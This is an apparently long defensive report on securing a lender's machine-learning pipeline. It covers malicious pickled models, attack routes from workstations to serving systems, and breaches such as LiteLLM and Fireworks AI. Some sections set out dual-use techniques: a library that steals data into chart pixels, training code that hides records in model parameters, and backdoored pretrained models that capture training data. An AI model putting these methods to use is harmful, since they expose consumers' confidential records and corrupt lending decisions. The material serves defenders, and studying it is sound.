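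These counts do not give a usable rate, because many of the files are successive versions of the same work. Kaggle is also an unusual setting, because its competitions reward speed, usually supply the data, and run the code on temporary machines isolated from the user's own. NVIDIA found no case of anyone loading a serialized object from a source that an attacker could easily hijack. The study is therefore good evidence that using pickle was a habit, but it provides little evidence that this harmed anyone.

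In *Shifting Left for Machine Learning*, Bhuiyan, Prowell and colleagues examined more settled code, in 36,022 Python scripts from 278 open-source projects that use supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the lender's does. They ran Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky patterns, and reviewed its alerts by hand to remove false alarms. They reported 3,964 security weaknesses of 22 types. The most common type, with 1,328 cases, was the use of a potentially dangerous function, which includes loading pickles.

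The reported total probably overstates the problem. The researchers counted every dangerous function without checking whether the project used it unsafely, so a project that loads only its own pickles would still be counted. They also recorded each of 110 hard-coded passwords under two types, and removing the duplicates leaves 3,854 weaknesses. Some of the published examples look harmless. One "password" is the standard placeholder for a word that a language model does not recognise, and one "weak random number" seems to choose a colour. The share of scripts with at least one weakness is also uncertain. The paper reports 9% to 16%, depending on the collection, but its raw counts give 7% to 12%, perhaps because the higher figures are averages across projects.

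Neither study looked for malicious files. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier work that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months of monitoring. That is a tiny fraction of the site's models, but it shows that attackers publish such files.

### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

Security organisations give each publicly known flaw an identifier called a CVE. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the number of CVEs for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. The count comes from the security company VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI.

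Attackers exploit very few recorded flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 recorded flaws, of which 1,363, or about 1.4%, had been exploited. A recorded flaw shows only that an attack is possible. To use the NeMo flaw against the lender, an attacker would still have to get a data scientist with an old version of NeMo to load a crafted model.

The 1.4% is a rough figure, and the count of exploited flaws varies widely by source. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 from January to August. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that draws on several catalogues, lists 674 for eight months of 2026. It also advises against dividing exploited flaws by recorded ones. More organisations can now issue CVEs, which increases the number of records without changing how common attacks are.

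Cornelißen gives a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and its exploitation in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers have had little time to exploit many of the flaws recorded this autumn, so the share they eventually exploit may be higher than 1.4%.

The 1.4% figure covers all kinds of software, and some flaws are much more attractive to attackers than others, so it isn't the chance that a particular flaw on a lender's workstation will cause harm either. Cornelißen recommends four questions that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses to decide which flaws government bodies must fix first: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is already on a list of exploited ones, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. These are sensible questions for a server, but the first could mislead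 the lender, because a laptop behind a firewall would score as unexposed even though its user downloads models from strangers. For flaws in loading files, a more useful question would be where the files come from.

The CVE count also omits almost all of the risk from pickle files. JFrog explains that running code from a malicious pickle does not warrant a CVE for the library, because the format allows this by design. The lender could therefore eliminate every known flaw and still run an attacker's code if someone opened a malicious pickled model from the internet.

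## From the workstation to the rest of the pipeline

The harm that hostile code on a workstation can do depends on which parts of the pipeline an attacker can read or change from it, either directly or with further credentials found along the way. These parts are the workstation's *reach*. A laptop with only one saved password can have a wide reach if that password opens a system that stores many others.

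### Reading, writing and starting jobs

Read access lets an attacker copy a component. This matters most for customer records, but notebooks, settings files and code often contain credentials that can give the attacker further access.

An attacker with write access to a component can change it, and the change affects whatever uses that component next. For example, an attacker who can edit the lender's feature code needs no login for the serving system, because the serving system runs that code.

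Permission to start jobs is easier to overlook because it seems to offer little more than the use of a bigger computer. But a training job usually runs under its own service account, which may have permissions that the person who started the job lacks. Whoever chooses the job's code can use all of that account's permissions. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes a test on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and deploying models. With only permission to create custom training jobs, the researchers could act as a service account that had access to every storage bucket in the project and every table in its data warehouse.

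Google fixed this after the researchers reported it, but in 2026 Unit 42 again found excessive default permissions on Vertex AI, this time in the service account behind an AI agent. Other providers probably have similar problems. A default account has to work for many customers' jobs, which gives any provider a reason to grant it broad permissions.

### The lender's access as a graph

A directed graph is a set of points joined by one-way arrows. In the graph below, an arrow from A to B means that someone who controls A can read B, change B, or change what B does.

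```
workstation     → data store       (reads customer records)
workstation     → code repository  (writes feature and training code)
workstation     → training job     (starts it and chooses its code)
workstation     → registry         (writes model files)
code repository → training job     (supplies the code it runs)
code repository → serving system   (supplies the feature code it runs)
training job    → data store       (reads customer records)
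training job    → registry         (writes the new model file)
registry        → serving system   (supplies the model it loads)
```

Suppose the lender's only check on a new model is an automatic accuracy test, and the serving system loads whichever version the registry marks as current. A compromised workstation can then affect everything that a chain of arrows leads to from it, including the serving system, even though no data scientist has a login for that system.

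When a data scientist runs a notebook that imports a malicious library, the library's code can find the data store password in a settings file and use it to open its own connection. The laptop may hold an extract of only a few thousand applications, but the password gives access to all the records that the data scientist's account can query.

Reaching the serving system takes longer. The malicious code uses the saved repository token to edit the training script, but the edit has no effect until the next scheduled training job. That job, which the whole team shares, fetches the latest script and runs it under its own service account. The script writes an altered model to the registry. The accuracy test would stop a model that predicts badly, but might pass one that predicts wrongly in only a few cases. The serving system then loads the new model and uses it to score the next applicant. The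 attacker has never connected to the serving system, and may have lost access to the laptop weeks earlier.

An obvious precaution is to stop workstations from writing to the registry. Before this change, the graph contains four routes from the workstation to the serving system:

1. workstation → registry → serving system
2. workstation → training job → registry → serving system
3. workstation → code repository → training job → registry → serving system
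4. workstation → code repository → serving system

The change removes only the first route. It is still worth making, because the other routes require the attacker to edit code or start a job, which someone may notice. But the attacker can still change the model through the training job, which has the permission that the workstation lost.

All four routes enter the serving system from either the registry or the code repository. Checks on both of these connections would cover every route, whereas blocking the routes at the workstation would mean removing three connections that data scientists use every day.

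### What IBM and JFrog reached

Researchers have tested similar routes on real machine learning platforms, the products that organisations use to train, store and deploy models. Hawkins and Thompson are members of X-Force Red, an IBM team that clients hire to attack their systems. Their *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* covers three commercial platforms, and Hawkins's later *Becoming the trainer* covers the infrastructure used for training. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024) covers six open-source platforms, and the company later looked for flaws in individual projects.

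| Tested by | System | Access at the start | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and Thompson | Vertex AI | Access token from an ML engineer's workstation | Models open to that engineer |
| Hawkins and Thompson | BigML | Access key found in public code | Private datasets |
| Hawkins | Microsoft's Azure ML, then MLflow | Azure ML login from a data scientist's workstation | MLflow password in a notebook, then the models in MLflow's registry |
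| Hawkins | Amazon SageMaker | Code repository token found on a file share | Training machine, with the credentials and data on it |
| Hawkins | Amazon SageMaker | Read-only access to SageMaker, write access to storage | Serving system |
| Hawkins | Azure ML | Access token obtained by tricking a data scientist | Serving system |
| JFrog | Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow | A network connection to the platform | The platform itself, by running code on it |
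| JFrog | Seldon Core | Permission to upload a model | Other models on the same server |
| JFrog | ZenML Cloud | Account that could only view | Administrator's powers, stored secrets and models |

These are demonstrations. Hawkins writes that X-Force Red has carried out the training-infrastructure attacks on clients with their consent, so the attacks work outside a laboratory. IBM's tests also start from valid credentials, so they measure how far an attacker can get with stolen credentials, not how easily they can be stolen. Starting from valid credentials is reasonable for a workstation that is already running hostile code.

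*Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on these platforms, cites IBM's work as showing that they are "vulnerable" to attackers with valid credentials. That word could mislead, because in most of IBM's tests the platform did what it was built to do for a user with those permissions, so the vendor has no flaw to patch. JFrog's ZenML Cloud result, by contrast, came from a mistake in how the service checked roles, which ZenML fixed promptly.

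In the SageMaker attack on the serving system, the attacker's account could read the registry but not write to it. However, a registry entry is mostly a record that points to a model file in ordinary cloud storage, and the account could write to that storage. Hawkins replaced the file with one that ran hostile code when the platform loaded it, and the registry entry did not change. So if the lender removes the workstation's permission to write to the registry but leaves its access to the underlying storage, an attacker can still use the first route.

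An attacker may not need access to the victim's storage. In 2026, Unit 42 described a flaw in Google's tool for uploading models to Vertex AI. Unless the user named a storage bucket, the tool used a predictable name and did not check who owned the bucket. An attacker could create a bucket with that name first, receive the victim's model, and replace it with a malicious one in the short time before Vertex AI retrieved it.

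Write access to storage can also let someone run code in scheduled jobs. Orca Security created an Azure ML test user who could only read and write one storage account, where the platform kept the scripts for its scheduled jobs. Orca's researchers replaced a script, and the next scheduled run executed their version. By default, the machine that ran the script could also use the permissions of the person who had created the machine. In this test that person owned the cloud subscription, so the researchers could make their test user an owner too. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes a related way to run code in other people's notebooks.

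Microsoft told Orca that this was intended, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the machine. But it changed the platform so that jobs run from a saved copy of their code. Later edits in storage no longer affect those jobs, though new jobs may still pick up altered files. An administrator who reads "storage access" in a list of permissions could easily miss that Microsoft treats it as access to the machine.

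The design of the serving system also affects how far an attack can spread. JFrog uploaded malicious models to two platforms, KServe and Seldon Core, and both ran the models' code. KServe isolated each model in its own container, and the researchers could not get from one model to another without also exploiting a flaw in the operating system. Seldon Core loaded all the models into one container, so a single malicious model could copy or alter the rest. If the lender served its marketing and loan-default models this way, anyone allowed to upload the marketing model could alter the loan-default model.

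JFrog also describes an attack route missing from the lender's graph, from the registry back to the workstations. Because data scientists load each other's models, an attacker who adds hostile code to the models in the registry can infect colleagues' machines as well as servers, and use the credentials on those machines to spread further. One compromised workstation could then give the attacker access to whatever any of the lender's 200 data scientists can read or change. The attack requires a model format that can run code when someone loads the file, so a registry that accepted only formats that store data without executable code would remove most of this risk.

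Criminals have exploited at least one weakness of the kind JFrog found. Ray, a system that spreads computing jobs over many machines, let anyone who could connect to it submit a job. JFrog cites the security company Oligo's finding that attackers had exploited this on thousands of servers open to the internet. Ray's maintainers disputed that it was a flaw, because their documentation restricts Ray to a "strictly controlled network environment". The lender's training service would presumably sit behind a firewall, but so would hostile code on a workstation. The lender's network is arguably not strictly controlled, because 200 people on it install packages from strangers.

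### "The workstation is not a production system"

A data scientist's workstation at the lender is not a production system, since no applicant's request passes through it, but a compromised workstation can still affect production through any credential, file or job that crosses from one to the other. At the lender, all three do. The repository token can be used to change live feature code, the serving system loads the model file, and the training job produces that file.

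The lender could reduce these crossings but not eliminate them, because its data scientists develop models on workstations and something they make there eventually has to reach production.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows how much damage an attack can do when it spreads beyond a workstation. Bybit approved its transfers through a website run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* reconstructs the attack from several investigations. On 4 February, a Safe{Wallet} developer ran a malicious Python project on a laptop. By the next day, the attackers had used temporary login tokens from that laptop to enter Safe{Wallet}'s Amazon cloud account. They spent about two weeks there before altering the code of the live website, which then changed the details of a Bybit transaction. On 21 February, they took about 400,000 ether, worth $1.5 billion,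 without breaking into Bybit's own systems.

In a second case, attackers stole keys through malicious releases of the Nx package, a tool for managing code, and used them to enter a company's GitHub repositories. SC Media's *Nx npm supply chain hack weaponized to breach cloud environment* reports that they then exploited the company's automated build system to get into its Amazon cloud account. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), the attackers went from the developer's machine to full control of the cloud account in less than 72 hours.

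Neither victim was attacked through a machine learning pipeline, and the Safe{Wallet} developer probably had more access than most data scientists do. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes the company as saying the developer was "one of the very few personnel that had higher access". Such attacks are also a small share of cloud break-ins. Google Cloud attributes 3% of the cases its investigators handled in the second half of 2025 to compromised software packages and similar supply-chain attacks. These are good reasons to think a given workstation is unlikely to bring down production, but they don't prove the manager's claim that it cannot.

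A weaker, defensible claim is that nobody can change production from one compromised workstation without getting past an independent check. Whether this is true of the lender depends on which arrows it has removed or guarded.

### What four controls cut

If workstations receive development-only data, meaning masked or artificial records, and their passwords no longer open the real data store, an attacker has no direct route from the workstation to that store. The training job can still read the real records, so an attacker who can choose its code can still reach them. This control also leaves every route to the serving system open.

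Limiting data scientists to masked samples or artificial records makes some everyday work harder. Suppose a fault in the credit bureau's feed corrupts one application in 50,000, and data scientists work with a masked sample of 10,000. The chance that the sample contains at least one corrupted application is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000, or about 18%. The fault will usually show up first in a training job on the full data, where the data scientist can't open the corrupted record and has to ask someone who can. Artificial records might not contain the fault at all.

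Short-lived credentials, which expire after a few hours, limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. A one-day limit would have made LiteLLM's exposed master key useless long before October. But expiry doesn't cut off the attacker's access while the hostile code is still running, because that code can take the next credential as soon as the data scientist logs in.

The Safe{Wallet} tokens lasted 12 hours, but the attackers were active in the cloud account for about two weeks. Elastic lists their method of keeping access as unknown. They tried and failed to register their own device for future logins, which is some evidence that the restrictions on temporary tokens helped. In the Nx case, the attackers used the build system to generate temporary credentials, so a short expiry did little to stop them.

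The main drawback is that people have to log in more often, and an overnight training run may fail when its token expires. Unless long jobs have their own renewable identity, some data scientists will probably create a permanent token to avoid these interruptions, which leaves the lender worse off than before.

**Separate build machines.** The lender could train release models only on fresh machines that take their code from the repository. Data scientists could no longer start these jobs with code they chose themselves, which would remove the second route. They would still need somewhere to experiment, so the lender would run a second training service whose jobs cannot write to the registry or its storage.

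The third route remains, because the release job runs whatever the repository contains. A separate machine also doesn't protect against a malicious package if it installs the same package. LiteLLM's build machine, for example, ran the hijacked Trivy scanner. The lender also pays for some training twice, and a data scientist who has a good model has to wait for the release service to train it again. The second version may differ slightly, and if so, somebody has to find out why.

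**Independent approval.** An organization could require a second person to approve every change to the repository's main code, and every model before the serving system loads it. This is the only one of the four controls that guards both arrows into the serving system, and so all four routes.

Review also takes the most staff time. If each of the 200 data scientists submits two changes a week and each change takes 15 minutes to review, the lender needs 100 hours of reviewing a week, the work of two or three full-time employees. Reviewers under that load may start to approve changes after a glance. The lender could reserve careful review for code used to train and serve live models, and let experiments through unreviewed.

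Approval works only if an attacker cannot grant it. The LiteLLM attacker did grant it in October, using stolen tokens, so the lender would need to require approvers to confirm with a physical device and prevent everyday accounts from changing the rules. Hawkins's SageMaker test suggests that an attacker could also swap the model file after approval. The approval should record the file's cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), and the serving system should refuse any file that does not match.

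Even a perfect approval process would do little to keep the customer records confidential. A data scientist's experimental job has to read real applications to train a useful model, and hostile code that starts such a job can read them too. To keep the records from leaking, the lender would have to limit which ones each job can open and block the job from connecting to the internet, even to download the new packages that data scientists expect to be able to install.

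## Exposure of confidential consumer data

Blocking a job's internet connection stops hostile code from sending records straight to an attacker, but records can leave the lender in other ways. A library can copy data while an analyst works on it. An attacker can use a stolen credential to open the data store from somewhere else. Hostile training code can hide records in a model, which the lender later shares without knowing they are there.

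These routes put different amounts of data at risk. A library can copy only the tables that the analyst loads, whereas a stolen credential gives the attacker access to everything its owner can query. Malicious code can hide only as much data in a model as the model can store, and the attacker must still obtain the file or query the model to recover it. Most of the evidence of real harm concerns stolen credentials, while the evidence for the other two routes comes mainly from researchers' demonstrations.

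### Copying data while an analyst uses it

Huneau and Huynh, in *How Python Data Science Libraries Can Be Hijacked*, describe a demonstration by the company Mithril Security. In their scenario, the owner of a confidential health dataset hires an outside data scientist, who sends back a notebook for the owner to run. The owner reads the notebook first. It contains only ordinary calls to well-known libraries and an import of a package called pandas-plotting, which sounds like part of pandas. Mithril wrote the package for the article, and it works as follows:

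1. When the notebook imports the package, its initialisation code replaces the pandas function that reads tables from files. Python allows this, because any code in a process can reassign the functions of libraries that the process has loaded.
2. The owner loads the health data. The substitute function calls the original one, keeps a copy of the table and returns the correct result, so nothing looks wrong.
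3. The owner draws a bar chart with Matplotlib, a popular chart library. The package has replaced one of its drawing functions too. The substitute draws the chart properly and then hides the first 500 rows of the table in the image.
4. The owner sends the chart to the data scientist, who extracts the rows.

Data can be hidden in the colours of an image's pixels. An image file usually records each pixel's red, green and blue as numbers from 0 to 255, and nobody can see the difference between a red of 200 and a red of 201. The last binary digit of each number can therefore carry a message. A chart of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 of these digits, enough for about 115 kilobytes, or 576 records of 200 bytes each.

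The chart, though striking, is probably the least important part of the demonstration because it works only if the attacker receives the image, as the hired data scientist does here. A stranger who publishes a package on PyPI would rarely see the lender's internal charts, and resizing an image or saving it in a compressed format such as JPEG would probably destroy the hidden message. If the workstation has an internet connection, the code can upload the table directly, as the malicious torchtriton package did with files from people's home folders.

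The replaced file-reading function is harder to defend against. Encrypting the file on disk doesn't help, because pandas has to work on the decrypted table. Reviewing the notebook doesn't help much either, because the malicious code is in the package.

Huneau and Huynh report no real theft by this method, and they end by promoting a Mithril product that keeps the data on a server and lets analysts run only a limited set of operations on it. Their commercial interest is obvious, but the idea is sound because a library on a workstation cannot copy a table that is never sent there. The drawback is that analysts can no longer use whatever library they like.

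### Opening the data store with stolen credentials

An attacker can copy a credential without anyone logging in with it, and someone can log in with it without taking personal records. News reports about stolen credentials often treat the copying, the login and the taking of records as a single event.

| Case (2026) | Credentials exposed | Attacker logged in | Personal records taken |
|---|---|---|---|
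| ownCloud, March | Possibly, on build systems | Not reported | None, according to the company |
| Over 2,500 organisations, March | Yes, according to two security firms | Unknown for most | Unknown for most |
| Mercor, March | Reportedly | Reportedly, through a private network service | Claimed by an extortion group, unverified |
| Uber's data at Fireworks AI, October | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 149,346 people |

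The first three cases came from the March campaign that hijacked Trivy and then LiteLLM. ownCloud, which makes file-sharing software, said the Trivy compromise had affected its build systems but no customer data.

Mercor recruits specialists who help AI companies, including OpenAI, train their models. Smalley reports in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that the company confirmed an incident and said the LiteLLM compromise had affected thousands of firms. Hartman (2026) writes in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that Mercor was the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that the campaign had harmed it.

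The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes from Mercor. Hartman lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. Smalley describes the claim as "hundreds of gigabytes" and says Mercor did not immediately answer questions about it. Neither amount comes from Mercor, and an extortion group has reason to exaggerate. Mercor's confirmation is good evidence of an intrusion linked to LiteLLM, but it doesn't establish how many people's records the attackers took.

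The attackers reportedly got in with a credential for Tailscale, a service that connects machines into a private network. If so, the credential let them search for a database from inside the network but did not directly open one. Even if the lender keeps its data store off the public internet, an attacker who steals a database password from a data scientist's workstation could still use it, because the workstation would usually hold the network credential too.

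Attackers can also use stolen credentials quickly. Hartman summarises an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that the attackers ran a free secret-scanning tool to test which keys still worked. Within 24 hours of a successful test, they were listing the databases, storage and other resources in the victim's cloud account. If a data scientist at the lender reports a malicious package on Friday afternoon, replacing the passwords on Monday may well be too late.

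In August, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that the security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock had linked credentials stolen through LiteLLM to more than 2,500 organisations, including Cisco, Samsung, the insurer Munich Re and the London Stock Exchange Group. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, tested some of the keys and found that they still worked nearly five months after the attack, even though the organisation they belonged to insisted it had replaced them.

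Both could be telling the truth, because creating a new key does not necessarily disable the old one. Staff may move every program to the new key and never revoke the old one. LiteLLM similarly left its own master key working.

The figure of 2,500 counts organisations whose credentials the attackers copied. It doesn't show how many of those organisations the attackers entered or how many lost consumer records. CloudSEK's count of 434,000 compromised build pipelines is even further from a count of victims, because it includes about 174 pipelines for each organisation. The figure of 2,500 may also be too low, because some keys contain nothing that identifies their owner.

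### Driving licences at Fireworks AI

Of the four cases, the Fireworks breach most clearly shows the loss of personal records, but it fits poorly in a discussion of insecure libraries. Fireworks AI runs and trains models for other companies. On 6 October 2026, it found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for the company.

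*Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) cites Uber's filing with Iowa's attorney general, which dates the access to 7 October. Regulatory disclosures put the total at 149,346 people, 2,999 of them in Iowa. *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (Lazzaroni, 2026) gives the same total from a filing in Texas on 13 November. Early counts of such incidents can be badly wrong. On the day of the Texas filing, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) counted only about 7,870 people because it had notices from just three states.

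The stolen data included images of licences and the names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers extracted from them. Uber had set up alerts for the environment, but none fired. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes a former driver's complaint against Fireworks. According to the complaint, Uber attributed the lack of alerts to Fireworks having validated the credentials and permitted the data flows, which made the theft resemble the vendor's normal work. No court has tested the complaint's allegations, but this part is easy to believe.

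Nobody has publicly traced the stolen credentials to a library. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) gives Fireworks' account, which does not mention a library. The malicious LiteLLM release of 21 October cannot have caused the first intrusion, because the theft happened two weeks earlier. A second intrusion followed on 24 October, but Fireworks says the attackers reached its development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them. Someone could have used a key stolen in March, since some of those keys still worked in August, but no evidence supports this.

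The case is therefore not evidence of how often libraries cause such thefts. It does show what an attacker can do with a working credential, and an attacker could do the same with one stolen by a malicious package. The lender's equivalent would be a vendor that reads payslips or identity documents for it and holds a key to the folder where they are stored.

Fireworks attributes the attacks to a group that sells access to other people's language models. If that is right, the attackers may have taken the licences only because they came across them. A lender whose data no thief would seek out could still lose its records to someone who wanted its computing account.

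The damage also reached two other Fireworks customers. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. David says that credentials in the stolen records led to a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in Cursor's extension marketplace. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says the exposed data included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces. Most transcripts had no label showing who wrote them, but Notion still advised affected customers to replace any password they had pasted into a chat.

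### Hiding records in a model

Suppose the lender blocks both of these routes by training its models on a machine with no internet connection and no saved credentials, and letting only the finished model leave. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov found in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) that hostile training code could still get data out by putting it in the model.

If the attacker will later obtain the model file, the simplest method resembles Mithril's chart and hides customer records in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up most of the model. Programs often store each parameter in four bytes, and overwriting the lowest byte changes the parameter by at most about 0.003%. Hostile code can wait until training has finished and then write the records into these lowest bytes.

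At one byte per parameter, a neural network with 10 million parameters can hold 10 megabytes of hidden data, or 50,000 records of 200 bytes each. A simple credit score with 200 parameters can hold only one such record. The lender therefore faces little risk from this method in a small model that predicts loan defaults, but a network that reads scanned payslips could leak the details of tens of thousands of applicants.

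Rounding the parameters to fewer digits would erase a message in the lowest byte. Song and colleagues also described methods that are harder to remove, in which the hostile code changes the training objective so that the parameters' values or signs encode the data. They tested their attacks on CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten categories), two face datasets and two text datasets, and the altered models were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones.

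Hostile code could also use cruder methods, such as adding an array of customer records to the model file. Anyone who checks the file size should be suspicious if a 200-parameter scoring model takes up 10 megabytes. Some models contain training records even without an attack. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, makes predictions by comparing new cases with stored old ones, so anyone who receives the model also receives the stored records.

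Song and colleagues also considered an attacker who never sees the model file and can only submit inputs and read the model's outputs. The hostile code adds made-up training examples whose labels encode the secret data, and the model memorises them along with the real ones. The attacker later regenerates the made-up inputs, submits them and reads the data from the labels the model returns. If the model has eight possible labels, each output reveals three bits (2³ = 8).

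The 2017 attack is slow. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) reports that it needed 1,960 invented examples to encode one reduced-quality CIFAR10 image, and recovered only about 25 to 50 images. Even 25 images require 49,000 invented examples, almost as many as the 50,000 real images in the training set. As more are added, memorising them increasingly interferes with the model's real task.

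The lender's model would leak even more slowly. An applicant sees only approval, refusal or further analysis, which reveals at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Extracting one 200-byte record (1,600 bits) would therefore take about 1,010 loan applications, each with an invented applicant and a matching credit report. A 200-parameter score could not memorise that many arbitrary answers anyway. The attack is more plausible against a large model that outsiders can query freely and cheaply.

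### Finding out who was in the training data

An attacker needs far less information from the model to determine only whether it was trained on a particular person's record. This is called membership inference, and in the standard version the attacker already has the record. Ordinary models leak some of this information because they tend to make more confident predictions on examples from their training data.

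Chen and Pattabiraman showed that altered training code can make it much easier to tell from a model's output whether a person's record was in the training data. Their attacker supplies the code but cannot watch it run, and can only query the trained model. The code pairs each training record with a secret artificial example and makes the model memorise that example. To check for a person's record, the attacker works out the matching artificial example and submits it to the model. If the model has clearly memorised the example, the record was in the training data.

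Their first version trained the model on a mix of real and artificial examples. It identified about 52% of training records at a false positive rate of 0.1%, wrongly flagging one in a thousand records from outside the training data. It also raised the model's error on new data by about 16%, which a user might notice. The researchers traced both problems to the different distributions of the real and artificial examples. After they corrected for this, the attack identified over 99% of training records on average at the same false positive rate, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. They tested it on five standard datasets, including CIFAR10, and 13 model designs.

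The low false positive rate matters because most people an attacker might test are not in the data. Suppose the attacker has records for 101,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the lender's training set. With a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack flags 990 of the 1,000 and 100 of the others, so about 91% of the people it flags are in the data. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag 1,000 of the others, and about half the flags would be wrong.

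A careful user could easily miss the attack. Standard privacy audits query the model with real records or slight variations of them, and in these tests the altered models leaked about as much as normal ones. The altered models leak more only when queried with the secret examples. Reading the training code might reveal the attack, but Chen and Pattabiraman cite a survey in which more than 64% of participants, on average, admitted using outside code without inspecting it.

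In the lender's case, the harm would be fairly limited, because the attacker must already have a person's exact record and learns only that the person borrowed from this lender. That may help a fraudster write a convincing email. The harm would be much more serious for a model trained only on people who had gone bankrupt, or on patients with a particular disease. The attack also relies on the spare capacity of deep neural networks, which a small credit-scoring model lacks.

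One defence, differential privacy, puts a mathematically guaranteed limit on how much any single record can influence the trained model, but it usually makes the model considerably less accurate. The training code has to apply this limit, so a lender that gets its training code from the attacker can't rely on differential privacy for protection.

Later work suggests that attackers can extract training data without hostile training code. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Feng and Tramèr tampered with the parameters of a pretrained model, the kind that many teams download and train further on their own data. The tampered model captured individual examples from that data, which the attacker could later recover.

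Hiding data in a model is worthwhile for an attacker only when the lender has properly isolated its training, because code that can reach the internet can upload the table much more easily. This attack is therefore a low priority for most organisations. It is more relevant to those that isolate training because they plan to give the resulting model to outsiders.

### When the lender must tell someone

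The duty to notify generally depends on what happened to personal data, so a stolen password does not always trigger it.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule covers lenders other than banks, which have different regulators and rules. A lender under the rule must notify the Commission within 30 days of discovering that someone acquired the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without authorisation. Encrypted data counts as unencrypted if an unauthorised person accessed the key. The lender must also treat unauthorised access to unencrypted data as acquisition unless it has reliable evidence to the contrary.

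State laws generally govern notices to consumers. Since January 2026, for example, California has required notice within 30 days of discovering or learning of a breach, with some allowance for police investigations and for working out what happened. Whether a notice is on time can depend on when the count starts. The complaint against Fireworks says that Uber sent its notices on 10 November. That was 32 days after Fireworks alerted Uber, but 28 days after Uber's own investigation established that the intruder had reached personal information.

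If the lender also had customers in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation would apply to their data. Article 33 requires an organisation to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. The regulation's definition of a breach covers unlawful alteration as well as disclosure, so tampering with applicants' records could count even if no outsider read them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the Article 33 deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so the lender should check which version is in force.

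The hardest case is when an attacker probably copied a password but may never have used it. To show that nobody took the records, the lender needs logs of what the account read, stored where someone with the stolen password cannot alter them.

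## Manipulation of inputs, training and models

An attacker with write access to part of the pipeline can change the lender's decisions without copying any records. The attacker might want to get loans for people the lender would normally refuse, or to cause losses.

### Four kinds of manipulation

The attacker can change the training data, the training code, the finished model, or live inputs as they pass through the pipeline.

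| What changes | Example at the lender | When decisions change | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live input | Feature code halves the debt-to-income ratio | With the next application | Restoring the feature code |
| Training data | Past defaults appear as repaid loans | After the next training job | Correcting the data and retraining |
| Training code | The training script teaches the model a hidden exception | After the next training job | Correcting the code and retraining |
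| Stored or loaded model | One of the model's coefficients drops from 4 to 2 | When the serving system loads the model | Loading a clean copy |

Routine retraining can reverse an unnoticed manipulation if the attacker changed only the model file, because the next training job replaces that file with a clean one. If the attacker changed the training data or code, retraining produces another bad model.

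An outsider who controls no component can do much less. An applicant who earns $5,000 a month and would owe $2,750 a month in debt payments has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.55, but can lower it to 0.275 by claiming to earn $10,000. This is *evasion*, which means getting a wrong answer from an unaltered model by choosing what to submit. It affects one application, and the lender can catch it by asking for a payslip. That check would not catch feature code that halves the ratio, because the code runs afterwards. The payslip, the application and the customer data store would all still show $5,000, and only the computed feature would be wrong.

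Outsiders can also affect the training data a little, since each loan eventually becomes a training example. But they would have to take out a real loan, and either repay it or default, for each row they add. An attacker with write access to the dataset can change thousands of rows in seconds.

### Halving one feature

Suppose a simplified version of the lender's model uses only two features:

```
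risk of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
z = −2.2 + 4 × (debt-to-income ratio) + 0.5 × (late payments)
```

The first line turns any value of z into a probability, with z = 0 giving 50%. The lender approves applicants whose risk is below 50%. (A real lender's limit would be much lower, but this one keeps the arithmetic simple.)

For an applicant with a ratio of 0.55 and two late payments, z = −2.2 + 2.2 + 1.0 = 1.0. The risk is 73%, so the lender refuses the loan. If altered feature code halves the ratio to 0.275, then z = −2.2 + 1.1 + 1.0 = −0.1. The risk falls to 48%, so the lender approves the same applicant. The model file is identical in both cases, so comparing it with the approved copy would not reveal the altered code.

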